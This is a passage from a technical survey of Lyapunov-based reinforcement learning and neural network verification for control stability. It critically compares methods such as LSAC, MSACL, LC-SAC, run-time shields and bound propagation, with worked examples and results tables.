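In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control with Stability Guarantee*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used one network as both critic and Lyapunov candidate. Their Lyapunov actor–critic (LAC) replaces the reward with a cost that is zero at the target. Its critic Q(x, u) estimates the discounted cost of taking action u in state x and then following the policy, and training constrains the policy so that this function decreases. A discounted value function can rise along trajectories that converge, so the constraint can exclude policies that work. According to Kushwaha and Biron (2026) in *LC-SAC*, the decrease condition in this line of work holds in expectation or with high probability, which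 is weaker than Lyapunov's requirement that it hold at every state.

### Learning from old transitions

POLYC is on-policy, so it uses only transitions from the current policy and discards them after each update. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC need less new data because they reuse old transitions from a replay buffer. But an old transition records the result of an earlier policy's action, so V may decrease along that transition and still increase under the current policy.

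Gill and Constantiescu deal with this by making the action a second input to the Lyapunov function, L(x, u). Their algorithm, LSAC, adds this function to SAC. One round of training goes as follows.

1. Run the current policy and store each transition (x, u, r, x⁺), where r is the reward.
2. Draw a batch of stored transitions and compute D = (L(x⁺, π(x⁺)) − L(x, u))/Δt for each, using the current policy's action at x⁺.
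3. Adjust L to reduce the average of max(0, −L(x, u)) + max(0, D + μ), plus L(0, π(0))². The constant μ is the required rate of decrease.
4. Draw a new batch and update the ordinary critic Q, which here estimates future reward.
5. Adjust the policy to reduce the average of α log π(u|x) − Q(x, u) + β max(0, D + μ), where α rewards randomness and β sets the weight of the Lyapunov penalty.

L is already at its minimum at the target, so it cannot fall by the fixed amount μ there, and the loss in step 3 cannot be zero everywhere. Gill and Constantiescu propose to train with μ and then check stability with μ set to zero. That check still allows L to stay constant, and it needs separate evidence that L is positive away from the target. Elsewhere they treat a loss that includes μ and converges to zero as a certificate, but their own argument rules this out.

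In a comparison over 100,000 training steps and ten random seeds, LSAC reached a higher reward than SAC, PPO, LAC and POLYC on the standard pendulum swing-up task, and did so in fewer steps. Along simulated trajectories, LSAC's Lyapunov function rose at some states, but at fewer than LAC's and POLYC's did. Gill and Constantiescu added the same function to PPO for a simulated quadrotor with 13 state variables. This version matched POLYC's best reward and converged faster.

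These experiments support the claim about data efficiency better than the claim about stability. Gill and Constantiescu mention a theorem on "almost Lyapunov" functions, which allows violations in small regions, but they did not check its conditions. They acknowledge that their algorithms lack theoretical support and that they tuned μ and β by hand.

### Requiring decrease over many steps

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *MSACL*, store sequences of n transitions instead of single ones and aim for exponential stability. With their settings, V has to satisfy

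‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ 2‖x‖² and V(x_k) ≤ 0.85ᵏV(x₀) for k = 1, …, n − 1.

Together these conditions imply ‖x_k‖ ≤ √2 · 0.92ᵏ‖x₀‖. The algorithm gives each recorded state a label e_k, which is +1 if the state satisfies this bound on distance and −1 if it does not. Apart from a penalty for leaving the quadratic bounds, the loss for V is a weighted average over k of

w_k · max(0, e_k(V(x_k) − 0.85ᵏV(x₀))).

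The factor w_k reduces the influence of actions that the current policy is less likely to take than the policy that recorded them.

When the label is +1, the loss penalises too slow a decrease in V. When the label is −1, the sequence does not converge fast enough, so the sign flips and the loss penalises a decrease in V. This keeps V from indicating progress where there is none, but it also means that a low loss is not evidence of stability. For example, if the closed loop is x⁺ = 2x, every label is −1, and V = x² gives a loss of exactly zero even though the state doubles at every step.

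The policy receives the stability signal separately. The algorithm averages 0.85ᵏV(x₀) − V(x_k) over the sequence and makes the first recorded action more likely if the average is positive and less likely if it is negative. As in PPO, clipping limits the size of each change. The update uses only the recorded outcome, so it doesn't need a derivative of the plant.

Zhang and colleagues trained every algorithm five times on each of six simulated tasks and kept the policy from the run with the highest reward. They then started that policy from 100 fixed states. The table gives the percentage of trials that came within 0.01 of the target.

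| Task | MSACL | SAC | LAC | POLYC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pendulum | 98 | 74 | 78 | 69 | 0 |
| Ducted fan | 100 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Two-link arm | 100 | 67 | 100 | 60 | 48 |
| Car tracking | 99 | 85 | 17 | 90 | 85 |
| Quadrotor tracking | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LAC does much better than plain SAC on the two-link arm and much worse on the car. LAC's quadrotor came within 0.2 of the target in every trial, but it took 472 steps on average to get there and then stayed for about 21 steps. MSACL's quadrotor came within 0.01 of the target after about 50 steps and spent roughly two thirds of the remaining time within that distance, so even this policy does not settle exactly. The table shows the best of five runs, so it gives little information about how reliably each algorithm trains.

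Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the longer sequences. On the quadrotor, no trial came within even 0.2 of the target with n = 1 or n = 5, while every trial did with n = 10 or more. But with n = 1 the stability loss disappears because there is no later state to compare with x₀, so this setting does not test a one-step decrease condition. Each update also trains the ordinary critic on all n transitions of every sequence, so some of the benefit may come from the extra data. The method uses the standard theorem for exponential stability, and they acknowledge that their learned V has no formal guarantee.

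### A Lyapunov function from a fitted model

LC-SAC computes its Lyapunov function before reinforcement learning begins. Kushwaha and Biron record transitions under a conventional feedback controller with added noise. They form a vector z from the tracking error and several bell-shaped functions of it, then fit matrices A and B so that z⁺ ≈ Az + Bu. Solving the undiscounted optimal control problem for this linear model with a quadratic cost gives the Lyapunov function V(z) = zᵀPz + c, where the constant c makes V zero at the target.

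The rest is SAC with a constraint. For each state in a batch of 256, the algorithm predicts z⁺ under the policy's action and computes the violation max(0, V(z⁺) − V(z)). It averages the worst quarter of these into a single number v and adds λ(v − ζ) to the policy loss, where the tolerance ζ is 10⁻⁶. The model supplies the derivative of z⁺ with respect to the action. After each policy update, the multiplier changes by

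λ ← λ + 0.001(v − ζ), kept between 0 and 50,

so the penalty grows for as long as violations exceed the tolerance. An initial ramp keeps both steps small early in training.

The stability theorem covers only the fitted model. Its claim of asymptotic stability also extends to the setting used in the experiments, but that setting requires only that V not increase, which does not prove convergence.

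Kushwaha and Biron weaken the model's link to the plant further by dividing A by its largest eigenvalue modulus when that modulus exceeds 1. For the cartpole, it is 1.31. An unstable plant can have a stabilising solution, as x⁺ = 2x + u does, although they argue that the control problem would have none without this division. In a scalar version, x⁺ = 1.31x + u becomes x⁺ = x + u. Zero action then satisfies the constraint in the model while the real state grows by 31 per cent a step. On three-dimensional quadrotor tracking, this change and two others reduced the violation loss at step 4,000 from 868 to about zero. Training failed before the changes and worked after them, but the loss fell partly because it was computed with a different model and a different V.

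Kushwaha and Biron compared four algorithms over five random seeds. One variant averages the violations over the whole batch and omits the ramp. Another drops the constraint and adds w(V(z) − γV(z⁺)) to the reward, a technique called reward shaping. The table gives the best evaluation return, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Task | SAC | LC-SAC | Whole-batch average | Reward shaping |
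|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, stabilisation | 106 ± 52 | 110 ± 44 | 132 ± 1 | 130 ± 1 |
| Cartpole, tracking | 113 ± 52 | 116 ± 43 | 141 ± 1 | 137 ± 3 |
| 2D quadrotor, stabilisation | 124 ± 16 | 113 ± 15 | 116 ± 15 | 67 ± 39 |
| 2D quadrotor, tracking | 196 ± 11 | 181 ± 14 | 189 ± 7 | 46 ± 41 |
| 3D quadrotor, stabilisation | 166 ± 23 | 151 ± 5 | 146 ± 16 | 12 ± 12 |
| 3D quadrotor, tracking | 147 ± 10 | 126 ± 7 | 136 ± 14 | 8 ± 2 |

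On the cartpole, some SAC runs collapsed, one to a return of 1.7, and the whole-batch variant prevented this. On the quadrotors, LC-SAC's return is 8 to 15 per cent lower than SAC's. It is 9 per cent lower on both stabilisation tasks, although the paper's abstract says the constrained versions improve on or match SAC there. The spread across seeds narrows clearly in three-dimensional stabilisation but widens in two-dimensional tracking. With five seeds, the evidence for more repeatable training is strongest on the cartpole and mixed elsewhere.

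Reward shaping worked on the cartpole and failed badly on the quadrotors. Like the terms that strict dissipativity adds to a cost, the shaping terms cancel in the discounted sum except at the starting state, provided the last one vanishes, so even perfect learning would not make the policy more stable. Kushwaha and Biron attribute the failure to the automatically set weight w, which let the shaping term overwhelm the task reward. They conclude that a hard constraint is essential. However, their multiplier is itself a capped penalty weight, and they tried only one way of choosing w, so the result shows that this form of shaping fails but does not rule out better-tuned ones.

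### Overriding the policy at run time

A policy trained with a penalty can still violate the decrease condition when it runs. A shield checks each action before it is executed and changes it if V would not fall fast enough. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) built such a shield for robot arms in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*. Slotine and Li's classical adaptive controller supplies the main joint torques, and a policy trained with SAC adds a correction. The Lyapunov function is V = xᵀP(x)x, where a network produces a matrix P(x) whose eigenvalues are never below 0.001, so V is positive for every nonzero x, whatever the network's weights.

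The shield requires V̇ + αV ≤ 0, where V̇ is the rate of change of V. An arm's acceleration depends linearly on the torque τ, so the requirement takes the form bᵀτ ≤ c, with b and c computed from the current state. If the proposed torque violates it, the shield applies the nearest torque that does not:

τ* = τ − ((bᵀτ − c)/‖b‖²)b.

With a single joint, b = 2, c = 1 and a proposed torque of 3, the shield applies 0.5. If b = 0, torque has no effect on V̇, so the condition holds only if V falls fast enough without it. Cirrincione and Fagiolini prove that the shield has a solution at every state if and only if V meets this requirement wherever b = 0. If it does, and if the model is exact and torque is unlimited, V decays exponentially as long as the trajectory stays in the region considered.

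Their typical constants make this a weak guarantee. V lies between 0.001‖x‖² and about 100‖x‖², and α is at most 0.5, so the theorem gives ‖x(t)‖² ≤ 10⁵e^(−t/2)‖x(0)‖². This bound takes 23 seconds to fall to the starting value, but the test episodes last five seconds. The state x contains the joint angles as well as the tracking error. If both went to zero, the reference would too, but the arm in the tests follows a sine wave. The theorem's assumptions therefore cannot hold indefinitely in this task.

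On a simulated two-joint arm with normal friction and a 0.4 kg payload, the shielded policy had a tracking error of 0.194 radians, against 0.416 for the adaptive controller alone. At 0.2 kg the shielded policy's error was 3.6 against 0.42, and with no payload it was 22.1 against 0.50. From 0.6 kg upwards the shielded policy was 7 to 28 per cent worse than the adaptive controller. Cirrincione and Fagiolini trace the failure at zero payload to states where the gradient of V is close to zero, and so is b. Dividing by ‖b‖² in those states turns a small violation into a very large torque.

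In a separate test at 0.4 kg, the tracking error was 0.397 without the shield and 0.247 with it, so the learned V did help near the middle of the training conditions. A second theorem accounts for model error by tightening the constraint by a margin equal to the size of that error times a bound on V's gradient. With a margin of 0.5, the tracking error rose to 0.443, worse than the adaptive controller's. Given the paper's conservative gradient bound of about 600, that margin would cover a model error of less than 0.001. On a seven-joint arm, a shield that intervened in 36 per cent of steps tracked about as well as a controller with an exact model.

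### From a low violation loss to stability

Lyapunov's theorem requires the decrease condition to hold at every state of a region, but a training loss averages over sampled states. For the clipped plant with u = −0.7x and V = x², suppose training samples states uniformly between −5.1 and 5.1. V rises only beyond ±5, in 2 per cent of the interval, and the average violation is 0.002, compared with an average V of 8.7. Yet the closed loop diverges from every state in that 2 per cent. LC-SAC's average over the worst quarter of a batch would give these states more weight, but it can miss a smaller set just as easily.

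Zero violation at every sample would not rule out violations at the states in between. If the change in V over a step has a known Lipschitz constant and is negative by a sufficient margin at samples that cover the region densely enough, it is negative throughout the region. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Cirrincione and Fagiolini state a bound on the worst violation, with an error term that shrinks like N^(−1/(d+2)) for N samples and d variables. For their two-joint arm, with d = 10, halving the error term takes 4,096 times as many samples. The bound also fails if its empirical violation is an average, as in training, because with unlimited data it would imply that the worst violation is no higher than the mean. The bound must use the largest sampled violation instead.

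Samples from a replay buffer cover a region unevenly because they come from states that earlier policies visited. Cirrincione and Fagiolini draw only half of their training states from the buffer. They sample a third uniformly over the operating region and find the remaining sixth by searching for states with large violations. In their review of the field, Kushwaha and Biron say the main open problem for Lyapunov methods is whether certificates remain valid under approximation and distribution shift.

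The theory also tends to assume that training succeeds. A network of a given size may be unable to represent any valid Lyapunov function for the policy, and even if it can, gradient descent may not find one. The analysis of LC-SAC shows that a small gradient step on the penalty reduces the violation at one state, but the analysis ignores the reward and all other states. In the experiments, violations levelled off at about 0.008 on the cartpole and 0.099 in three-dimensional quadrotor tracking, far above the tolerance of 10⁻⁶. For the shielded arm, Cirrincione and Fagiolini prove that training converges to a stationary point, but the proof leaves out the replay buffer and several other parts of the implementation. The training constraint also permits an average violation up to a positive limit, so even an ideal solution may violate the decrease condition at some states.

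A proof that the Lyapunov function V decreases throughout a region is valid regardless of how training found V. Some methods search for counterexamples, train on them and then attempt such a proof. These methods need equations for the plant, which model-free training does not require.

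## Proving the decrease condition for a neural network policy

The simplest way to prove the decrease condition is to check it on a grid, with a margin that covers the states between grid points. Let D(x) = V(x⁺) − V(x) be the change in V over one step of the closed loop. Suppose that D has Lipschitz constant L on the region of interest, and that every state x in the region lies within a distance τ of some grid point g. Then D(x) ≤ D(g) + Lτ, so D is negative throughout the region if it is below −Lτ at every grid point.

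In the clipped example with V = x², D(x) = −0.75x² for x between −1 and 1. Its slope is at most 1.5 in magnitude, so L = 1.5. With τ = 0.01, a hundred grid points cover the interval, and the test requires D to be below −0.015 at each of them. The test fails wherever |x| is below 0.141. V decreases there, but the decrease shrinks to zero at the equilibrium while the margin Lτ stays fixed. Halving the width of the unproved interval requires four times as many points, and some interval around the equilibrium remains unproved with any finite grid.

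The same spacing requires 10⁴ points in two dimensions and 10¹² in six. A computer that checks a million points a second would need 12 days for six dimensions and about 300 years for eight. If the bound on L is ten times too high, τ must be ten times smaller, and the six-dimensional grid grows by a factor of a million. Practical verifiers therefore use large boxes where V falls quickly and small ones where it falls slowly, and most replace the single constant L with tighter local bounds.

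### Near the equilibrium

Most verifiers exclude a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, do this and acknowledge that the result can be practical rather than asymptotic stability. The set in which trajectories end up can also be much larger than the excluded neighbourhood. Suppose V lies between 0.125‖x‖² and 2‖x‖², and the proof excludes a ball of radius 0.3. V can be as high as 0.18 inside that ball, and states up to 1.2 from the equilibrium can have the same value, so the proof guarantees only that trajectories end up within 1.2 of the equilibrium.

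A numerical tolerance has a similar effect. A code example in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) requires V(x⁺) to stay below 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶. Applying this inequality repeatedly brings V down to about 10⁻⁵, but below that level V may rise again. For V = x², this leaves an uncertainty of about 0.003 in the final state. That is harmless for most machines, but it does not guarantee convergence.

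A separate local argument can cover the region around the equilibrium that the verifier leaves out. *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates* (Pauli and Barreau, 2026) uses the policy u = −Kx plus a learned correction that shrinks at least as fast as ‖x‖² near the equilibrium. The matrix K stabilises the plant's linear approximation, and close enough to the equilibrium the correction is too small to affect stability. The closed loop is therefore locally exponentially stable whatever the network's weights are. The paper's theorem does not give the size of the neighbourhood in which this holds, but a complete proof needs it to show that the neighbourhood covers the whole region the verifier leaves out.

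### Training against counterexamples

Verification is usually part of a training loop called counterexample-guided synthesis. A learner proposes a Lyapunov function, often together with a policy. A second procedure searches the region for a state where the decrease condition fails. If it finds one, it adds the state to the training data and the learner tries again. The loop ends when a verifier proves that no such state exists.

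Take the closed loop that sends (a, b) to (2b, 0.3a), for which a² + b² is not a Lyapunov function. Suppose the learner may adjust the number p in V = a² + pb². Over one step, V changes by

(0.09p − 1)a² + (4 − p)b².

With p = 1, the search returns the state (0, 1), where V rises by 3. If the learner overcorrects to p = 12, the search returns (1, 0), where V rises by 0.08. V falls at both states only if p is between 4 and 11.1, and every value in that range works. At p = 5, both coefficients are negative, which proves the decrease condition for all nonzero states.

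A neural network has hundreds or thousands of adjustable numbers instead of one, and the loop may never end. The search procedure largely determines how much computation each round takes. Earlier methods called a formal verifier in every round. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) uses projected gradient descent instead. It starts from many random states, moves each one in the direction that increases the violation, and puts it back in the region whenever it leaves. This is fast on a graphics card, but failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists, so Yang and colleagues run the formal verifier after training. During training they penalise large weights, which keeps the networks' slopes low and makes the final proof easier.

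Ledesma Martin and Pauli report that joint training from random weights often fails, because a random policy may destabilise the plant, and then no V can prove it stable. They first train the policy to imitate a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the optimal linear controller for the plant's linear approximation and a quadratic cost, then train V for that policy, and finally adjust both together. The procedure does not use reinforcement learning, although the resulting policy is the same general kind of neural network.

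### Satisfiability solvers and mixed-integer programs

A satisfiability solver looks for values that make a logical formula true. To verify the decrease condition, one uses it to search the region for a state where V does not decrease. If the solver proves that there is none, the condition holds. The solver dReal can handle sines and exponentials as well as polynomials. It divides the region into boxes and discards every box in which interval arithmetic rules out a violation. Any box that remains may contain a real counterexample, or it may be one that the solver could not resolve at its numerical tolerance.

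*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) used a satisfiability solver both to find counterexamples and to prove the final result. According to Yang and colleagues, the method struggled with more than two state variables, and others have reported errors and trouble reproducing it. Deeper networks are hard to verify even in two dimensions. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) used the solver dReal to check only that a pendulum's V was positive away from the equilibrium. This took 0.06 seconds for a V with two layers, 55 seconds for three layers and more than an hour for four.

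Mixed-integer programming exploits the structure of ReLU networks, which consist of linear maps and units that compute max(0, y). The clipped example contains one such unit. For x between 1 and 4, its closed loop is x⁺ = 0.5x + max(0, 0.7x − 1). With V = |x|, the amount by which V falls is

F(x) = 0.5x − max(0, 0.7x − 1).

The input to the unit, y = 0.7x − 1, lies between −0.3 and 1.8. The program represents the output z with a variable a that can only be 0 or 1, a second variable s, and the constraints

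y = z − s, 0 ≤ z ≤ 1.8a, 0 ≤ s ≤ 0.3(1 − a).

If a = 1, then s = 0 and z = y, so the unit is on. If a = 0, then z = 0 and the unit is off. In each case F is linear and easy to minimise. Its smallest value is 0.5 with the unit off and 0.2 with it on, so V falls at every state between 1 and 4.

This encoding of the network is exact, but k units that can be on or off give up to 2ᵏ cases. The solver can rule out many cases together, though the worst case remains exponential. In addition to the policy, the verification problem contains V twice, at x and at x⁺.

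The encoding must also represent the plant, but a pendulum's dynamics contain a sine, which is not piecewise linear. Dai, Landry and colleagues used mixed-integer programming in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021). According to Yang and colleagues, this approach requires a piecewise linear approximation of the plant, so the proof applies to the approximation. A later method by Wu, Clark and colleagues (2023) instead encloses the true dynamics between certified linear bounds on each small cell of the state space. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use the same technique. Because the actual next state x⁺ lies within these bounds, proving that V decreases for every x⁺ within them proves that it decreases for the true dynamics.

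Yang and colleagues found that the implementation by Wu and colleagues had skipped parts of the region when checking a six-dimensional aircraft model. The corrected implementation failed to verify that system, and the largest system for which the method worked was a four-dimensional cartpole. A formal proof of this kind therefore depends on the checking program being correct, because an error in tracking which parts of the region have been checked can make an unproved result look proved.

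### Bound propagation with branch-and-bound

The verifier α,β-CROWN computes a lower bound on F over a box, rather than solving the problem exactly, and splits the box if the bound is too low. Li and colleagues describe how it derives the bound.

1. Write F as a sequence of elementary operations, such as multiplications, sines and ReLU units. F can include the plant and V as well as the policy.
2. For each nonlinear operation, compute the range of its inputs over the box and find two linear functions, one above the operation and one below it throughout that range.
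3. Start at the output and work backwards, replacing each nonlinear operation with one of its two linear functions. To keep the result below F, use the lower one where the operation has a positive coefficient and the upper one where the coefficient is negative.
4. The result is a linear function of the state that lies below F on the whole box. Its minimum is at a corner and takes almost no time to compute. If the minimum is positive, F is positive on the box.

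For a ReLU unit whose input y lies between a negative number ℓ and a positive number u, the upper line is u(y − ℓ)/(u − ℓ). The lower line is αy, where the verifier can choose any α from 0 to 1 to tighten the bound. If the input has the same sign throughout the box, the unit is linear there and needs no approximation.

In the clipped example, the unit's input lies between −0.3 and 1.8, so the upper line has slope 1.8/2.1. The unit has a negative coefficient in F, so step 3 uses this line:

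F(x) ≥ 0.5x − (1.8/2.1)(0.7x − 0.7) = 0.6 − 0.1x.

The smallest value on the box is 0.2, at x = 4, so one pass proves the decrease condition from 1 to 4. Interval arithmetic gives only F ≥ −1.3, because it combines the smallest value of 0.5x, at x = 1, with the largest output of the unit, at x = 4. It needs six pieces to prove the same result, which it gets by repeatedly halving the boxes that fail. Linear bounds avoid this mismatch because they account for both terms depending on the same x.

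With larger networks, linear bounds are often too loose to prove the decrease condition on the first pass. Splitting the box helps because a line follows a curve more closely over a shorter range, and the inputs to more ReLU units keep the same sign throughout the box. One rule is to split the box along the variable with the largest product of the box's width and the absolute value of that variable's coefficient in the linear bound. A graphics card can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

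The verifier usually searches for counterexamples by projected gradient descent before attempting a proof, since a single violation shows that the decrease condition fails. The verifier can end with a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, neither.

Yang and colleagues compared bound propagation with mixed-integer programming on networks trained with Wu and colleagues' method. Bound propagation took 129 seconds on the cartpole, against 448 for mixed-integer programming. On the six-dimensional aircraft it took 217 seconds against 1,935, with both verifiers checking the same incomplete set of regions. On a pendulum it was slightly slower, at 11.3 seconds against 7.8, because startup took up most of its running time.

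### Choosing the region to verify

Verifiers of this kind work on boxes, but Lyapunov's theorem requires a set that trajectories cannot leave, and a box is rarely such a set. Earlier methods proved the decrease condition on a whole box B and then certified the largest sublevel set of V inside it. They therefore had to prove the condition near the corners of B, where the policy may fail, even though the certified set excludes those states.

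Yang and colleagues ask for less. They choose a number ρ and verify that every x in B satisfies at least one of the following:

V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ is in B,

where κ is a positive minimum rate of decrease. States with V below ρ then keep V below ρ and remain in B, so the part of B where V < ρ is invariant. Requiring x⁺ to be in B also prevents a trajectory from jumping out in a single step. The verifier repeats the test for different values of ρ and uses bisection to find the largest one that passes.

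Suppose the clipped example has B = [−6, 6], V = x² and κ = 0.05. The decrease condition cannot hold on all of B because the state grows when |x| > 5. The weaker condition holds for ρ up to about 19.7, which certifies every starting state with |x| below 4.44. States with |x| between 4.44 and 5 also converge, but too slowly at first to meet the required rate.

The certified set can also extend to the faces of the box. Yang and colleagues give the example x⁺ = 0.9x in two dimensions with V = ‖x‖². Their condition certifies the whole square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, whereas the older method certifies only the largest disc inside it. With six variables the difference would be much greater, since the largest ball inside the cube fills only 8 per cent of it.

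For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, which has six state variables, training with the new condition produced a policy that the verifier could certify. With the older condition, the search kept finding counterexamples throughout training. Long and colleagues later combined a similar test with their multi-step condition.

Yang and colleagues also verified policies that do not observe the full state. A second network, the observer, estimates the missing variables from sensor readings, and the estimation error becomes part of the closed loop's state. For a pendulum with only an angle sensor, that state has four dimensions instead of two. The pendulum's motor could apply at most a third of gravity's maximum torque, whereas the motors of earlier verified pendulums could apply about eight times that maximum.

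In continuous time, the verifier has to bound the gradient of V as well as V itself. α,β-CROWN does this by adding the gradient calculation to the sequence of operations it bounds. Because a trajectory cannot jump, the verifier checks that the motion points inward wherever the certified set touches a face of the box, instead of checking the next state. Li and colleagues verify the decrease only between an inner and an outer sublevel set. This proves that trajectories enter the inner set in finite time, but not that they converge to the equilibrium.

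### Making networks easier to verify

Li and colleagues report that counterexample-guided training usually needs a specially chosen starting point and can still produce networks that are hard to verify. Certified training addresses this by using the verifier's bounds as the training loss. The bounds consist of ordinary arithmetic on the network's weights, so gradient descent can improve them directly. The algorithm divides the region into boxes and minimises the average of

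max(0, −lower bound of F on the box).

If training cannot bring the bound on a box above zero, the algorithm splits the box. The loss covers every state in each box, so a loss of zero would prove that F is nowhere negative, which a zero loss on samples would not. For the planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues report that a model from certified training took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

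Another approach limits the networks' slopes in advance. Wei and colleagues build V and the policy from layers that enforce a chosen Lipschitz constant. From this they derive bounds on the second and third derivatives, which make each box more informative. Let m be the centre of a box and r the distance from its centre to a corner. A Lipschitz constant K gives F ≥ F(m) − Kr, which is the grid argument again. With the slope at the centre and a bound H on the second derivative, the estimate in one dimension becomes

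F(m) − |F′(m)|r − ½Hr².

For the decrease 0.75x² from the first example and r = 0.01, the Lipschitz bound fails for |m| below 0.141, and the second-derivative bound fails for |m| below 0.024. The advantage grows as the boxes shrink because the error term depends on r². In the worst-case analysis by Wei and colleagues, making the tolerance 100 times smaller in six dimensions multiplies the number of boxes by 10¹² with Lipschitz bounds, but by 10⁶ with second-derivative bounds. Clipping the policy's actions introduces kinks, so the decrease condition needs a separate bound, which Wei and colleagues derive.

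Their algorithm also reports success when its upper and lower bounds on the minimum agree to within a tolerance δ. In that case the condition could still fail by up to δ. The decrease condition requires V to fall at a minimum rate, so V still falls if that rate exceeds δ everywhere outside the excluded ball. The check that V is positive has no such margin, so it needs a lower bound of at least zero.

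Halving the Lipschitz constant of V cut the verification time for a robot arm from 9.5 hours to 5.1. This is not necessarily an improvement because, as Wei and colleagues point out, multiplying V by a half leaves its sublevel sets unchanged but makes a fixed tolerance twice as coarse relative to V.

The shape of V matters as well as its slope. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared several networks whose structure makes V positive away from the equilibrium, so the verifier only has to check the decrease condition. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz network keeps V between fixed multiples of ‖x‖², here 0.125 and 2. The input-convex network produces a convex function, to which they add a multiple of the sum of the absolute values of the state variables. They trained each type five times for a pendulum and for a vehicle following a circular path, both with two state variables. After verifying the training region,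 they tried to verify successive rings around it without further training. The table gives the average area of the certified region.

| Type of V | Pendulum | Pendulum, after expansion | Vehicle | Vehicle, after expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyak–Łojasiewicz network | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Quadratic form | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |
| Input-convex network | 50 | 256 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Unconstrained ReLU network | 40 | 194 | 9.8 | 16.0 |

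The Polyak–Łojasiewicz network did best on the pendulum, but the quadratic form did better than every neural network on the vehicle after expansion, so a more flexible V does not always help, at least on small problems. Tightening the Polyak–Łojasiewicz network's upper limit from 2‖x‖² to 0.5‖x‖² increased the area of the expanded pendulum region from 558 to 1,511 in a single run, probably because rounder sublevel sets fill more of a box. The pendulum areas count several full turns as separate states, and the pendulum's motor is about eight times as strong as gravity.

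Some newer methods reconsider which states or dynamics to train on. Zubov's equation characterises the region of attraction exactly. In continuous time, it looks for a function W that satisfies

∇W(x)·f(x, π(x)) = −ψ(x)(1 − W(x)),

where ψ is a chosen function that is positive away from the equilibrium. W is zero at the equilibrium and approaches 1 at the edge of the region of attraction. For ẋ = −x + x³ and ψ = 2x², the solution is W = x², which reaches 1 at x = ±1, exactly where convergence stops. Ledesma Martin and Pauli credit a 2025 method that combines training based on Zubov's equation with α,β-CROWN with less conservative certified regions. For most plants the equation has no convenient solution, and a network only approximates W, so the decrease condition still needs formal verification.

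Pauli and Barreau train the closed loop to match a surrogate system that is stable by design. At each state where V would not fall fast enough, the surrogate removes just enough of the motion along V's gradient to restore the required decrease. The loss is the average squared difference between the real motion and the surrogate's. If the difference is smaller than a learned function ω everywhere outside the neighbourhood covered by the local argument, the real closed loop is globally asymptotically stable.

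This condition on the difference is equivalent to the ordinary decrease condition. The difference is max(0, v + ω), where v is the component of the real motion along V's normalised gradient. It is smaller than ω exactly when v is negative, that is, when V falls. The same inequality must therefore still be verified even though the surrogate is guaranteed to be stable, and Pauli and Barreau state that this must be done after training. They searched numerically for states where no action could make V fall and found none, but note that this is not a formal certificate.

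### Verification time and dimension

The following table gives verification times from two of the methods. Yang and colleagues used bound propagation on discrete-time plants. Wei and colleagues used derivative bounds on continuous-time plants with disturbances. The times from Wei and colleagues cover only the decrease condition, for a two-layer V on one graphics card.

| Closed loop | Dimensions | Yang and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
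|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| Pendulum with angle sensor only | 4 | 94 seconds | – |
| Cartpole | 4 | – | 13 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 hours | 8.4 minutes |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 hours | – |
| Robot arm | 8 | – | 9.5 hours |

The two columns cannot be used to compare the verifiers' speed, because the plants, networks, regions and excluded neighbourhoods differ. Wei and colleagues also ran α,β-CROWN on their own networks. It took 4.4 seconds on the pendulum, compared with 0.7 for their method, but on the other plants it stopped with invalid numbers or an internal error. Those failures are weak evidence about how well bound propagation would scale if the software handled these expressions correctly. On one of the easier checks for the robot arm, α,β-CROWN was about as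 fast as their method once both used the same simplified region.

In Wei and colleagues' results, the time increases 38-fold from four dimensions to six and 68-fold from six to eight. If the trend continued, ten dimensions would take about a month. This estimate is rough because the higher-dimensional plants are also more complicated. Yang and colleagues also name dimension as the main limitation of their method.

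Besides speeding up verification, Wei and colleagues certified 72 per cent of the pendulum's state space with a two-layer V, compared with 29 per cent for Chang and colleagues' method and 23 per cent for the linear regulator. Their motor can apply about one and a half times the largest torque from gravity. The proof covers every disturbance below a known limit because they assumed the worst one at each state.

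### Verifying a policy that already exists

In all these experiments the designers chose or trained the policy with verification in mind, so they could reduce its slopes, set its size and correct it whenever the search found a counterexample. Yang and colleagues also subtract the network's output at the target, so that the policy produces exactly the action needed to stay there. The policies in Ledesma Martin and Pauli's experiments have 177 parameters. A policy with two hidden layers of 256 units, a common size in reinforcement learning, has about 67,000 even with only two inputs and one output.

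Verifying a finished policy requires keeping it fixed and training only V. A counterexample may then mean that V is wrong or that the policy fails from that state. Simulating the closed loop from that state can help tell which. If the trajectory diverges, no V can certify the state, and the region must shrink or the policy must change. If it converges, a different V may work. Verification is also harder if the system settles slightly off target, because the verifier can locate the resting point only approximately.

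*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal et al., 2024) uses neural network verifiers to prove that a controller trained by deep reinforcement learning brings a simulated spacecraft to its goal while avoiding unsafe states. To make the proof manageable, the paper divides the task among a sequence of certificates instead of using a single function for the whole task.

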